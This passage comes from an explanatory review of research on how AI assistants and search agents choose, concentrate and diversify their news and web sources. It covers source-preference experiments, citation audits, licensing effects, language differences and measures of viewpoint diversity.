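Both experiments gave models a few prepared documents. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the live web. The models acted as agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, and handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. The agent wrote a search query, received up to ten results, and chose which ones, and how many, to show the user. The models included fairly recent ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and older ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

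Search results differ in quality, so a site that is often chosen may simply have better pages. To account for this, Song and colleagues used a separate model to label which of the user's requirements each result met, with the web address and source name hidden. These labels agreed with human annotators' labels about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. They also reran each search with the list rotated, so that every result appeared once in every position.

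From these comparisons they estimated a rating β for each source, much as chess ratings are estimated from games, allowing for which rivals each source had met. The average source has β = 0. They then turned the rating into a preference score:

τ = (e^β − 1) ÷ (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

Here ν accounts for ties, in which the agent selects both results or neither. A τ of 0.10 means the agent is expected to select the source's results 10 percentage points more often than those of an average source. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models for some of the most common sources.

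| Source | Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (research preprints) | Papers | +16 | +34 |
| Walmart | Shopping | +11 | +25 |
| Booking.com | Hotels | +6 | +21 |
| Amazon | Shopping | −6 | +27 |
| eBay | Shopping | −18 | +23 |
| Expedia | Hotels | −21 | −3 |
| Medium (a blogging platform) | Papers | −26 | −5 |
| Facebook | Hotels | −52 | −19 |

Source preference could even outweigh the quality of the match. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted only the cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agent typically picked the weaker result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better one came from a disfavoured source, compared with 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when both were neutral. The 68% applies only to these cases, so it does not mean that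 two-thirds of all searches ended badly.

A relabelling test confirmed that the name itself affects which result a model picks. The researchers took one result from a favoured source and one from a disfavoured source, removed the source names from the text, and swapped the web addresses. In shopping, a result was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to be picked under the favoured address, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick showed the largest effect, picking an item 82% of the time under a favoured address and 18% under a disfavoured one. The effect was smaller for papers (9 to 21 points) and hotels (2 to 24 points), and for hotels it was not statistically clear in three of the models.

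### Where the preferences come from

Khan and colleagues found that models' rankings of news outlets did not match how often the outlets' names appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. The comparison was meant to test whether models favour the names that appear most often next to words of praise, but it could not distinguish documents that praised an outlet from those that criticised it.

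Later stages of training can also change a model's preferences. Meta and DeepSeek each produced a model from the same Llama 3.1 8B base. On political news, Meta's model had a spread of 19 points, compared with 4 for DeepSeek's.

Song and colleagues showed that such training can create a preference where none existed. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. The better response always chose the product that met more of the user's requirements. Each product was labelled with a made-up source, such as Kelto or Varnis, and in one version Kelto was on the better product 80% of the time. After this training, when the models chose between equally good products, they picked Kelto's 70% to 75% of the time, up from about 50% before. When Kelto had been on the better product only 20% of the time, they picked it 25% to 29%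 of the time.

The models learned to use the source's name as a shortcut because it usually predicted the right choice, even though the training did not reward the name itself. An assistant could learn a similar shortcut if its training rewards accurate answers and those answers mostly come from the same few institutions, but the experiment does not show that existing models acquired their preferences this way.

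The same method can also weaken a real preference. Before training, three models picked Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54–63% of the time when the products were equally good. Training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time reduced this to 50–52%.

The other cause Song and colleagues propose is missing information. In one of their examples, a user wanted a machine-washable shirt for under $50, and neither search result gave a price. The agent chose the shirt from Walmart, reasoning that Walmart's prices are typically low. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products in such pairs, all five models they tested chose the favoured source less often, by 3 to 28 points.

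Prices are often unavailable, so the researchers also tried changing the models' assumptions with a prompt. Telling the models that a web address has nothing to do with price changed their choices by at most about one point. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. This agrees with Khan's finding that models follow a positive instruction more readily than an instruction to ignore something. But the shop may not be cheap, in which case the prompt would replace one unsupported assumption with another.

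The three experiments suggest that telling an assistant to treat all sources equally may not make it do so. None of them gave a model a user's list of trusted sites, so they do not show how far such a list would override the model's default preferences.

### Why agreement between models matters most

Strong preferences are less of a concern for monoculture if they differ between models. Suppose four assistants have equal numbers of users and draw on the same four outlets. If each assistant takes 70% of its material from a different favourite and 10% from each of the others, each user gets only 1.9 effective outlets, but the pool across all users has 4. If instead all four mildly favour the same outlet, taking 40% from it and 20% from each of the others, each user gets 3.6 effective outlets. But the pool also falls to 3.6, because the assistants share a favourite. If that outlet makes a mistake,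 someone who checks with a second assistant is also more likely to get the same mistake.

The evidence for shared preferences is fairly strong. Of the 12 common sources that Song and colleagues examined most closely, only Amazon and eBay were favoured by some models and avoided by others. Schuster's models agreed on the broad ranking of institutions over individuals, and Khan's agreed on the ranking of particular names. However, some of the tested models are closely related. Two of Khan's twelve are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so the twelve results are not fully independent.

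Most of the models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. None of the three studies tested OpenAI's or Google's flagship models, or any model from Anthropic. There is little reason to expect the preferences to vanish in better models, since Khan found stronger preferences in larger models and Song found stronger ones in the newer Qwen and Llama models. But a more capable model might be better at noticing when a source's reputation is irrelevant. Song's tests cover shopping, hotels and papers, so Khan's forced choices are the main evidence here on news. How far these preferences affect the citations in deployed assistants also depends on the search engine, which selects the sources the model sees.

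### Sound judgement or bias?

A source's track record is evidence, and a good researcher uses it. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that a newspaper is right 90% of the time and a social media user 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the newspaper is right is

(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

A model that sided with the newspaper would be using good judgement, even though the user is usually right. If three such users independently contradicted the newspaper, the newspaper's chance of being right would fall to about 41%, and the model should side with the users instead. If the three posts were copies of one another, that chance would still be 79%. Schuster's models failed this part of the test, because copying one user's claim influenced them far more than naming a second user did.

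By the same reasoning, favouring the NEJM for health papers and not for computer vision is sound. Some preferences in Song's experiment may be sound too. Among each model's 20 most common sources, those whose results met more of the users' requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. The correlations were 0.78 for shopping, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. The agents could see only titles, short extracts and web addresses, not the pages themselves. Someone looking for a hotel may well be better off with a booking page than with a Facebook post that mentions one more requirement, so some choices counted against the agents may have served the user.

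A preference for a source is a bias if it is stronger than the source's record justifies, or if it persists once the model has the facts that the source's name stood in for. One experiment partly tested this by adding prices to the product descriptions. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop about 94% of the time when both prices were the same and within the user's budget. Differences in delivery or returns might justify some of this preference, but the model had no information about either.

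The line is harder to draw for news and politics, because people disagree about which outlets have earned their reputations. Schuster and colleagues recommend no fixed ranking. They regard trust in institutions as generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people on the margins of society sometimes know better than official sources. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas a model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have favoured *Pravda*.

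## Do AI assistants cite a narrower set of sources than people and search engines use?

For news, AI assistants concentrate their citations on fewer outlets than people visit, and usually on fewer than search engines return. But across the web as a whole, one large audit found that AI search tools cite many sites that Google and Bing leave off their first page of results, and spread their citations slightly more evenly. Much of the disagreement between audits comes from what each one counts and what it uses for comparison. All of these audits tested default source preferences, and none gave an assistant a user's source list.

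### Citations compared with web traffic

Carragher and Carley compared how often AI systems cite news outlets with how often people visit the same outlets. The citation counts came from Ahrefs, a search-marketing data company that records which sites five AI systems cite when answering questions from Google's "People also ask" boxes. For each country and system, the researchers divided the HHI of citations by the HHI of traffic. A ratio of 2 means that citations are spread across half as many effective outlets as visits are. The table gives the median across countries.

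| System | Citations ÷ traffic, by outlet | Citations ÷ traffic, by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

The pattern holds in most countries. Grok's citations were more concentrated than traffic in 67% of the 76 countries, and Gemini's in 86%. The figures by owner cover only about 54 countries, because just 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news domains had a known owner. A second dataset, covering at most 31 countries, gave similar ratios by outlet for three systems (1.60 to 1.76).

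The number of links in an answer explains some of this. Suppose ten pages about a story are good enough to cite, and one large outlet always has one of the best two. An assistant that cites all ten gives that outlet 10% of its citations, while one that ranks the pages identically but cites only the best two gives it 50%. Carragher and Carley accept that some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable for this reason. The reader of the short answer still sees only two outlets, but listing more links would fix that without changing how the assistant judges sources.

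Traffic is also an imperfect baseline for citations, because it includes everything people do on a news site, such as checking football scores, while the Ahrefs citations all come from answers to questions. An outlet could have a large share of one and a small share of the other without any assistant favouring or avoiding it.

Concentration tends to increase more where ownership is more dispersed and where the public trusts the news less. This may be because assistants rely on a few well-known outlets in low-trust countries, but the researchers did not test this.

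### AI Overviews compared with a media merger

Carragher and Carley estimated what would happen if all Google search traffic to news sites passed through AI Overviews and reached outlets in proportion to how often AI Overviews cites them. The concentration of news ownership, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), would rise by 33.3% in the United States and by 26.3% in the median country.

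For comparison, they calculated that Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 raised US concentration by 9.9%, less than a third as much. The deal was worth over $110 billion and put CBS News and CNN under one owner.

The scenario is an extreme case, not a forecast. It assumes that people's reading will follow citations, which would take several years of data to establish. The paper cites an estimate that people click only about one in twenty AI citation links. If they read only the summary, the cited outlet gets little traffic, and a traffic index misses any influence its reporting had on them.

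A merger leaves readers with the same outlets under fewer owners, whereas the AI scenario sends them to a different mix of outlets. Regulators have long had procedures for reviewing mergers, but Carragher and Carley point out that no media regulator holds AI systems to account for their effect on concentration.

### Do different assistants cite the same outlets?

A narrow default affects the public more if every assistant shares it. Carragher and Carley ranked each country's outlets by traffic and by citations from each AI system, then measured how closely the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. A typical AI system's ranking correlated with traffic at 0.51. The systems' rankings correlated with each other at 0.65, higher than the roughly 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51) expected if popularity were all that two systems had in common.

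Something besides popularity therefore leads assistants to the same outlets. The models may share preferences, like those found in laboratory tests, or use the same search providers. The systems also answered questions from the same collection, so outlets that cover those subjects well would rank higher for every system.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that AI models' news citations differed more between companies than within them. The data came from Search Arena, a site where people ask two AI search systems the same question and choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced 366,087 citations, of which 9% went to news outlets. Yang compared the models' news citations using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two models cite the same outlets in the same proportions. Models from the same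 company scored 0.82 to 0.99, while those from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58.

OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. Google's most-cited outlet, indiatimes.com, got 4.3%, and Perplexity's, the BBC, got 3.2%. OpenAI's models cited 707 different outlets, but based on the shares Yang lists, their citations were as concentrated as if they had been split equally among about 12. The same calculation gives at least about 80 outlets for Google and 90 for Perplexity.

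These results can both be right because they measure different things. Cosine similarity depends heavily on the largest shares, so OpenAI's reliance on Reuters lowers its similarity to the others. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the outlets, not the size of the gaps between them. Two assistants can therefore rank outlets similarly and still differ greatly in how much they cite each one. A person who checks with a second assistant will probably see many of the same outlets, but all the assistants together cite a broader pool than any one of them does. Carragher and Carley likewise found that consulting several systems gives a reader meaningfully more diversity than consulting one.

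Users may put little pressure on companies to broaden their sources. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Users tended to pick longer answers, but their choices had no statistically clear relationship with the political leaning or quality of the outlets cited.

### Assistants compared with search engines

People who switch to an assistant often switch from a search engine, so search results are a more direct comparison than traffic. Kerche and colleagues made this comparison for news about nine Latin American countries. They wrote questions about 1,901 events from April and May 2025 and sent 49,207 requests to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models. They simulated a "local" user, who asked from the country concerned in its own language, and a "foreigner", who asked from the United States in English.

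Their measure of diversity starts with two answers. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of news outlets behind them. The chance that an outlet picked at random from the first matches one picked at random from the second is

(number of outlets in both S₁ and S₂) ÷ (number in S₁ × number in S₂)

If one answer draws on outlets A and B and another on B, C, D and E, one of the eight possible pairings matches, so the chance that randomly picking one outlet from each answer gives the same outlet is 1/8. The researchers average this chance over all pairs of answers and take the inverse to get the effective number of outlets. If a system picked evenly from a pool of 100 outlets, the expected average would be 1/100, which corresponds to a score of 100, whether each answer used two outlets or ten. Using few outlets per answer therefore doesn't automatically lower the score, but always picking the same top few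 does.

The table gives the scores for questions about events in the same country.

| System | Local user | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 |

For questions in English, every model drew on fewer effective outlets than every search engine did. Most of the gap exists because search engines return far more varied sources to English speakers than to local users, while the variety of the models' sources differs less between the two groups.

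For local users, Grok and Claude drew on more outlets than Google but fewer than Bing. When the researchers pooled questions about all the countries, Google scored 76.5 for local users, against 127.6 for Claude and 147.5 for Grok. A Brazilian or Mexican who switched from Google to Grok might well have seen a wider range of outlets.

The comparison has some limitations. Claude's location setting covered only five of the nine countries. The researchers could see only the pages GPT-4o mini cited, but counted every page the other models retrieved, so GPT-4o mini's score may look worse than it should. Two of the four models were small and cheap even when new, and all four are now well behind current models, so the ranking of the companies may have changed.

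Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, reached a similar result with a simpler test. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, and compared the outlets with those on Google News. Over the week, Google News had 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 11.1 for GPT-4o mini, 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically clear.

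GPT-4o mini returned almost as many links as Google News (1,657 and 1,677), but its links led to 127 domains, compared with 291 for Google News. Because the totals are so close, short answers can't explain the model's narrower range of sources.

### Is a test through the API a test of the app?

Both of these audits reached the models through an application programming interface (API), which developers use, rather than through the apps most people use. The two can give very different sources. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, put the same questions to both. The app and the API cited no domains in common in 60.9% of ChatGPT answer pairs and 43.4% of Gemini pairs. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which used questions from a test of social bias, a chat app and an API shared only 4% of their cited pages.

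An API test may still give a fair idea of how concentrated the citations are. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the ten most frequent domains made up 18.8% of citations in ChatGPT's app and 18.2% in its API, although the app favoured reviews and the API favoured manufacturers. But in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, the chat app cited 356 different sources on social-bias questions, about twice as many as the API's 179. The gap was much smaller on safety questions, where the app cited 540 sources and the API 473.

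### Why one large audit found more variety

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through the ordinary web pages of six AI search tools and two search engines, Google and Bing. Of all the domains that appeared, 37% came only from the AI tools. All six AI tools spread their citations somewhat more evenly than the search engines did, and all except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites.

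These results conflict less with the news audits than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of website. Their queries came largely from trending searches, and the most common subjects were entertainment, society and sport. News is a small part of what AI search cites (Yang's figure is 9%), so an assistant could cite thousands of hobby sites, shops and local organisations and still take most of its news from a dozen outlets.

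Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found that AI assistants cited a few sites often and many rarely. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, and 59.1% of the domains appeared only once. Government sites and Wikipedia made up a large share of the top 25, which included very few news outlets. In Yang's data, by contrast, the top 20 outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations.

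The choice of measure matters too. Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index, which runs from 0, when every cited domain gets the same number of citations, towards 1, when a few get nearly all of them. The index doesn't measure how many domains are cited, so it can be lower for an assistant that relies on fewer outlets. An assistant that cited only two outlets, equally often, would have a Gini of 0 and 2 effective outlets. An assistant that gave half of its citations to ten outlets and half to another 90, evenly within each group, would have a Gini of 0.4 but about 36 effective outlets.

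In Yang's study, Perplexity cited 1,430 news outlets and Google cited 881, and Perplexity's top 20 outlets received a smaller share of its citations than Google's did. Perplexity still had the higher Gini coefficient (0.77 against 0.69) because it cited so many outlets only once or twice.

In the Zhang audit, the clearest differences in Gini coefficient came from Gemini, which cited nothing in 38% of its answers, and Grok, which cited nothing in 82%. The researchers suspect that having so few citations partly explains the result. ChatGPT differed clearly only from Google. The evidence that AI search is less concentrated is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reaches different sites.

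The AI tools also offered less variety in a single answer than a search engine did on its first page, citing an average of 3.4 domains compared with 7.3. This gap may be closing for some products. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, ChatGPT cited 14.7 sources per answer, while the other three tools cited between 7 and 9.

A count of domains will exaggerate how much independent information an assistant draws on if many small sites publish text from the same few AI models. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through an AI-text detector, which flagged about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true shares may be higher, since the detector missed about 31% of a sample of articles from sites known for publishing AI text. Nearly all the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most-cited domains.

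### Licensing deals and blocked crawlers

AI companies pay some publishers for their content, and other publishers block the crawlers that collect pages for AI companies. This causes some of the narrowing, regardless of how a model judges sources. In *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined the results by putting 100 news questions to four AI tools, with personalisation turned off, and analysing more than 2,500 links.

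The BBC, Britain's most popular news source, appeared in none of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but it was a source for 52.5% of the answers from Google AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's. ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4% and the *Daily Mail* in none. Nielsen (2026) calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, from these data and reached the conclusion in his title, *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*. The sample is small, though, and the figure for AI Overviews covers only the 61 questions that produced an overview.

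Blocking explains the BBC's absence from ChatGPT fairly well. OpenAI told the newspaper City AM, in *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News to keep their content out of ChatGPT's answers. Perplexity still used the BBC, which had threatened it with legal action the year before, so a publisher's decision to block can have quite different effects on different tools. Google's two products differed from each other as much as rival companies' products did.

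Blocking can also lower the quality of the sources still available to AI assistants. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation. Like the opt-out from Google's AI answers, a block limits users' own lists of preferred sources as well as the default sources.

The effect of licensing is harder to establish. The *Guardian* was ChatGPT's most common source and also Gemini's, appearing in 53% of Gemini's answers. Its deal with OpenAI might help explain its rank in ChatGPT, but not its rank in Gemini.

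Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research provide better evidence. They compared ChatGPT's web version with its API over five weeks. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, 2025) reports that outlets with licensing deals were more common in the web version. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the study covered more than 24,000 answers to questions from German-speaking countries. Two outlets owned by Axel Springer, a licensing partner of OpenAI, made up about 13% of references in the web version and 2% through the API. *Welt* ranked first among sources in the web version and 61st through the API.

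Since both versions come from OpenAI, the gap must come from how the company builds the web product. Licensing is a plausible cause, but not the only one. The web version favoured well-known outlets in general, and public broadcasters' share was much higher there (34.6% against 12.2%). A stronger test would compare a publisher's citations before and after it signed a deal.

OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), a much larger study by two marketing companies, has the same problem. It reports that pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal get 48% more citations on ChatGPT than pages from publishers without one. But those publishers also get 46% more across all the AI search platforms in the study, so most of their advantage may come from being the large, well-known publishers that OpenAI chose to sign. Both companies also sell services to firms that want more AI citations,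 which is another reason for caution.

### How language changes the sources

The language of a question affects which sources an assistant finds, so its default sources differ between users. Carragher and Carley tested this with Search Arena conversations in which people wrote in their country's own language and the answers cited that country's news outlets. State-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the citations expected from their share of traffic, while commercial outlets of similar size received 0.61 times. Relative to their traffic, state outlets were therefore cited 1.65 times as often as commercial ones.

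The assistants cited large commercial outlets less than their traffic would predict, and less than state-controlled outlets of the same size. They did not cite state media far beyond their popularity. In Russia, state media received 0.78 times the citations their traffic would predict, compared with 0.64 for comparable commercial outlets. In China, the figures were 1.37 and 0.59.

When people asked in a country's national language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of this difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media. The data cover 16 countries, but these two supplied 58% of the 2,961 citations, so the result is weak evidence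 about most of the others. The Ahrefs data, which come mainly from questions in English, showed no preference for state media.

English-language and foreign sources can displace local ones even when people don't ask in English. In Kerche and colleagues' study, 41.3% of the news that search engines gave local users came from the users' own country. The share was lower than the search-engine average by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 9.2 for Claude, 9.5 for Grok and 11.6 for Perplexity. Grok gave local users one of the widest ranges of outlets but a smaller proportion of domestic ones, a loss that would not show up in a measure of concentration alone.

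The pattern did not hold for every type of user. For English-speaking users inside the country, GPT-4o mini returned a share of domestic news 5.9 points larger than search engines did. Local users had the worst results overall.

Evidence from other regions is similar. Yang describes an audit of Microsoft's Copilot by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. It found that Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources whatever the language of the question. In *ChatGPT as journalistic gatekeeper*, Hossain and Ekdale asked ChatGPT about its sourcing, and it rated Bangladeshi news outlets as less accessible and less credible than American ones. That study is weaker evidence about citations, because models' stated preferences often differ from their choices.

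People who ask in different languages can therefore get different default sources. A mistake by an outlet that assistants favour in Spanish may never reach people who ask in English. But where assistants replace local sources with foreign ones, readers in several countries come to depend on the same international outlets.

### What happens when the user asks for something else?

Most of these audits deliberately tested assistants without personalisation. IPPR turned personalisation off, Zhang and colleagues used private browsing and switched off ChatGPT's memory, and Kerche and colleagues sent each question with no history. This makes the assistants' default source choices easier to measure, but it doesn't show how much a user's own instructions can change them.

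Minici and colleagues came closest to testing different users. They repeated their audit with 16 invented readers, who were rich or poor, male or female, old or young, and on the left or the right. None of these descriptions made a statistically clear difference to the number of outlets, how evenly the model used them, or their political leaning, so telling the model only that its reader was on the right did not make it switch to right-wing outlets.

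A direct request about sources had more effect. When researchers in the Hamburg and Leibniz study asked ChatGPT for a broad mix of sources, it listed 1.9 times as many sites in the web version and 1.4 times as many through the API, according to The Decoder. The longer lists included more hyper-partisan sites and propaganda outlets such as news-pravda.com, which has reported ties to the Russian government. ChatGPT also sometimes linked to domains that did not exist, such as news-site1.com.

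This result is a reason not to measure success by counting sites. A request for variety gives the assistant no standard for judging which extra sources to include, and the easiest way to add variety may be to include sites that respectable outlets have good reason to ignore. A source list is more specific and might keep propaganda out, or bring it in if the user chose it.

Neither result shows what a source list would do, because invented readers and requests for variety are both different from a list. A model might ignore a reader's politics yet follow an instruction to prefer five named newspapers. Outside researchers may soon find it easier to study this in real use, because the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act in August 2026. Kerche and colleagues explain that vetted researchers can now request data from OpenAI to study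 risks to media pluralism, including how the system selects and personalises sources.

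## Does a narrower list of sources mean a narrower range of views in the answer?

The number of sources on a list doesn't determine how many views they carry. Suppose a user's ten favourite sites all run the same Reuters report of a factory fire. An answer that cites all ten has 10 effective outlets but only one account of the fire, so if Reuters got the number of injured wrong, all ten sites did too.

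Even a single newspaper can print opposing views. In its Room for Debate series, the *New York Times* invited several writers to answer one question in short essays. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) analysed 195 of these debates and found that 65.3% of the writers' main arguments were unique within their debate. Reddit is a more extreme case. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, the site's AI search tool, 10,000 questions, three times each. A typical answer drew on about seven communities, each with its own members and norms, but they would all count as one source in an audit of domains.

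Views can also disappear after retrieval, when the model writes an answer from documents that disagree. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) gives the example of two sources on a historical event, one claiming 15,000 casualties and the other 1,500. A model that averages them will report 8,250, which neither source supports, whereas reporting both figures shows the reader that the sources disagree.

Variety among the documents can matter even when a question has only one right answer. Ross (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave models exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or documents from different genres. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.) The questions were about invented facts, so the models could not answer from training. Documents from different genres improved correctness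 by 17% to 47%.

Counting outlets does not capture any of this, so *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) treats the similarity of answers and the concentration of their sources as separate measures that cannot substitute for each other.

### How to count the views in a text

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works on any collection of text. A language model splits each answer into individual claims. A second program then groups claims that mean the same thing, and a formula converts the group sizes into an effective number of claims.

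Two claims go into the same group only if each implies the other. "Banning cars makes city air cleaner" and "city air gets cleaner when cars are banned" belong together. "Banning cars cuts air pollution by 20%" gets its own group, because it implies the general claim but the general claim does not imply the 20% figure.

Suppose that a set of answers about banning cars from city centres contains 20 claims in five groups.

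| Claim | Times it appears | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The air gets cleaner | 10 | 50% |
| Shops lose trade | 4 | 20% |
| Shops gain trade | 3 | 15% |
| Disabled drivers need exemptions | 2 | 10% |
| Traffic moves to nearby streets | 1 | 5% |

Writing each share as a fraction pᵢ, the effective number of claims is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here D is 3.8, so the answers are about as varied as if they made 3.8 claims equally often. Ecologists use this formula, called Hill-Shannon diversity, to measure the variety of species in a habitat. It gives rare items more weight than the HHI does, so dividing 10,000 by the HHI of the same shares gives a lower figure, 3.1.

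A small sample can make a varied source look less varied than it is, because rare claims take longer to turn up. Wright and colleagues therefore estimate how complete each sample is. If n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of groups with one claim and f₂ the number with two, then

completeness = 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × (n − 1)f₁ ÷ [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In the example, n is 20 and f₁ and f₂ are both 1, so completeness is about 95%, which means the next claim has roughly a 5% chance of being new. The researchers cut the models' samples down to the same completeness before comparing them.

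The method counts claims, which are not quite the same as views. An answer that gives 30 different reasons for banning cars and none against would score far higher than one that gives a single reason on each side. Kim and colleagues came closer to counting views by extracting the main argument that each essay defended, but this leaves out any opposing view that an essay describes fairly before rejecting it.

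### Models compared with a web search

Wright and colleagues applied their method to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Each model responded to 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, which produced 70 million claims. The models answered once from training alone and once with passages from the top 20 Google results. For comparison, the researchers extracted the claims from up to 40 web pages that Google returned for each topic.

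Retrieval made the answers considerably more varied, raising the average effective number of claims per topic from about 940 to 1,600. The web pages were more varied still, at 3,110, compared with 2,621 for the most varied model, GPT-5. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) similarly found that, across 2.8 million search results from 243 countries, the text of Google's AI Overviews was less varied than traditional results in every subject category. The gap remained after a model paraphrased a sample of both kinds of text to remove differences in style.

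A fear of "knowledge collapse", in which people reach human knowledge through AI systems that pass on an ever narrower part of it, partly motivated Wright. The trend across models was more encouraging, with newer models making more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. However, larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones.

These scores measure population diversity, because they pool the answers to 200 prompts. Few people would ask about a topic 200 times or read 40 web pages on it. A person who asks once gets one answer, and Wright's figures do not show whether that answer contains more or fewer claims than the two or three pages the person might otherwise have read.

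### Do different models write the same thing?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, without giving them any documents. They converted each response into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how similar the responses were, with 1 as the maximum. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

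It is hard to tell how much of this similarity is a problem. Responses to unrelated questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, using responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest. Neither team collected human responses to the same prompts.

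Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated Jiang's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but much of that variety came from 132 responses that offered several metaphors. Among the responses that gave just one, the effective number was 1.9. The models could produce other metaphors, but these appeared mostly in responses that listed several.

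Kim and colleagues compared AI models with human writers on questions of public debate. They gave the *New York Times* questions to models from five companies and took each model's most representative main argument. Only 3.4% of these arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but no longer aiming for total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Other writers discussed how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or the religious meaning of purification.

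The contrast is probably somewhat too strong. Editors who invite people to a debate are likely to look for writers who disagree, and taking one representative argument per model discards any variety in that model's arguments. When the researchers asked each model for a deliberately varied set of essays, 45% to 82% of the arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that the human writers made. All five models together covered 98.1% of the arguments that several writers shared and 67.8% of those that only one writer made.

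### Do summaries keep the disagreements in their sources?

Jiang's and Kim's models had no documents, so they could only write what they had learned in training. An assistant that searches the web may have the opposing arguments in front of it. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with such arguments. They gave three models web pages with conflicting answers to 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and had them write three-paragraph reports on the subject of each question. They then split every report into claims and checked each claim against each page.

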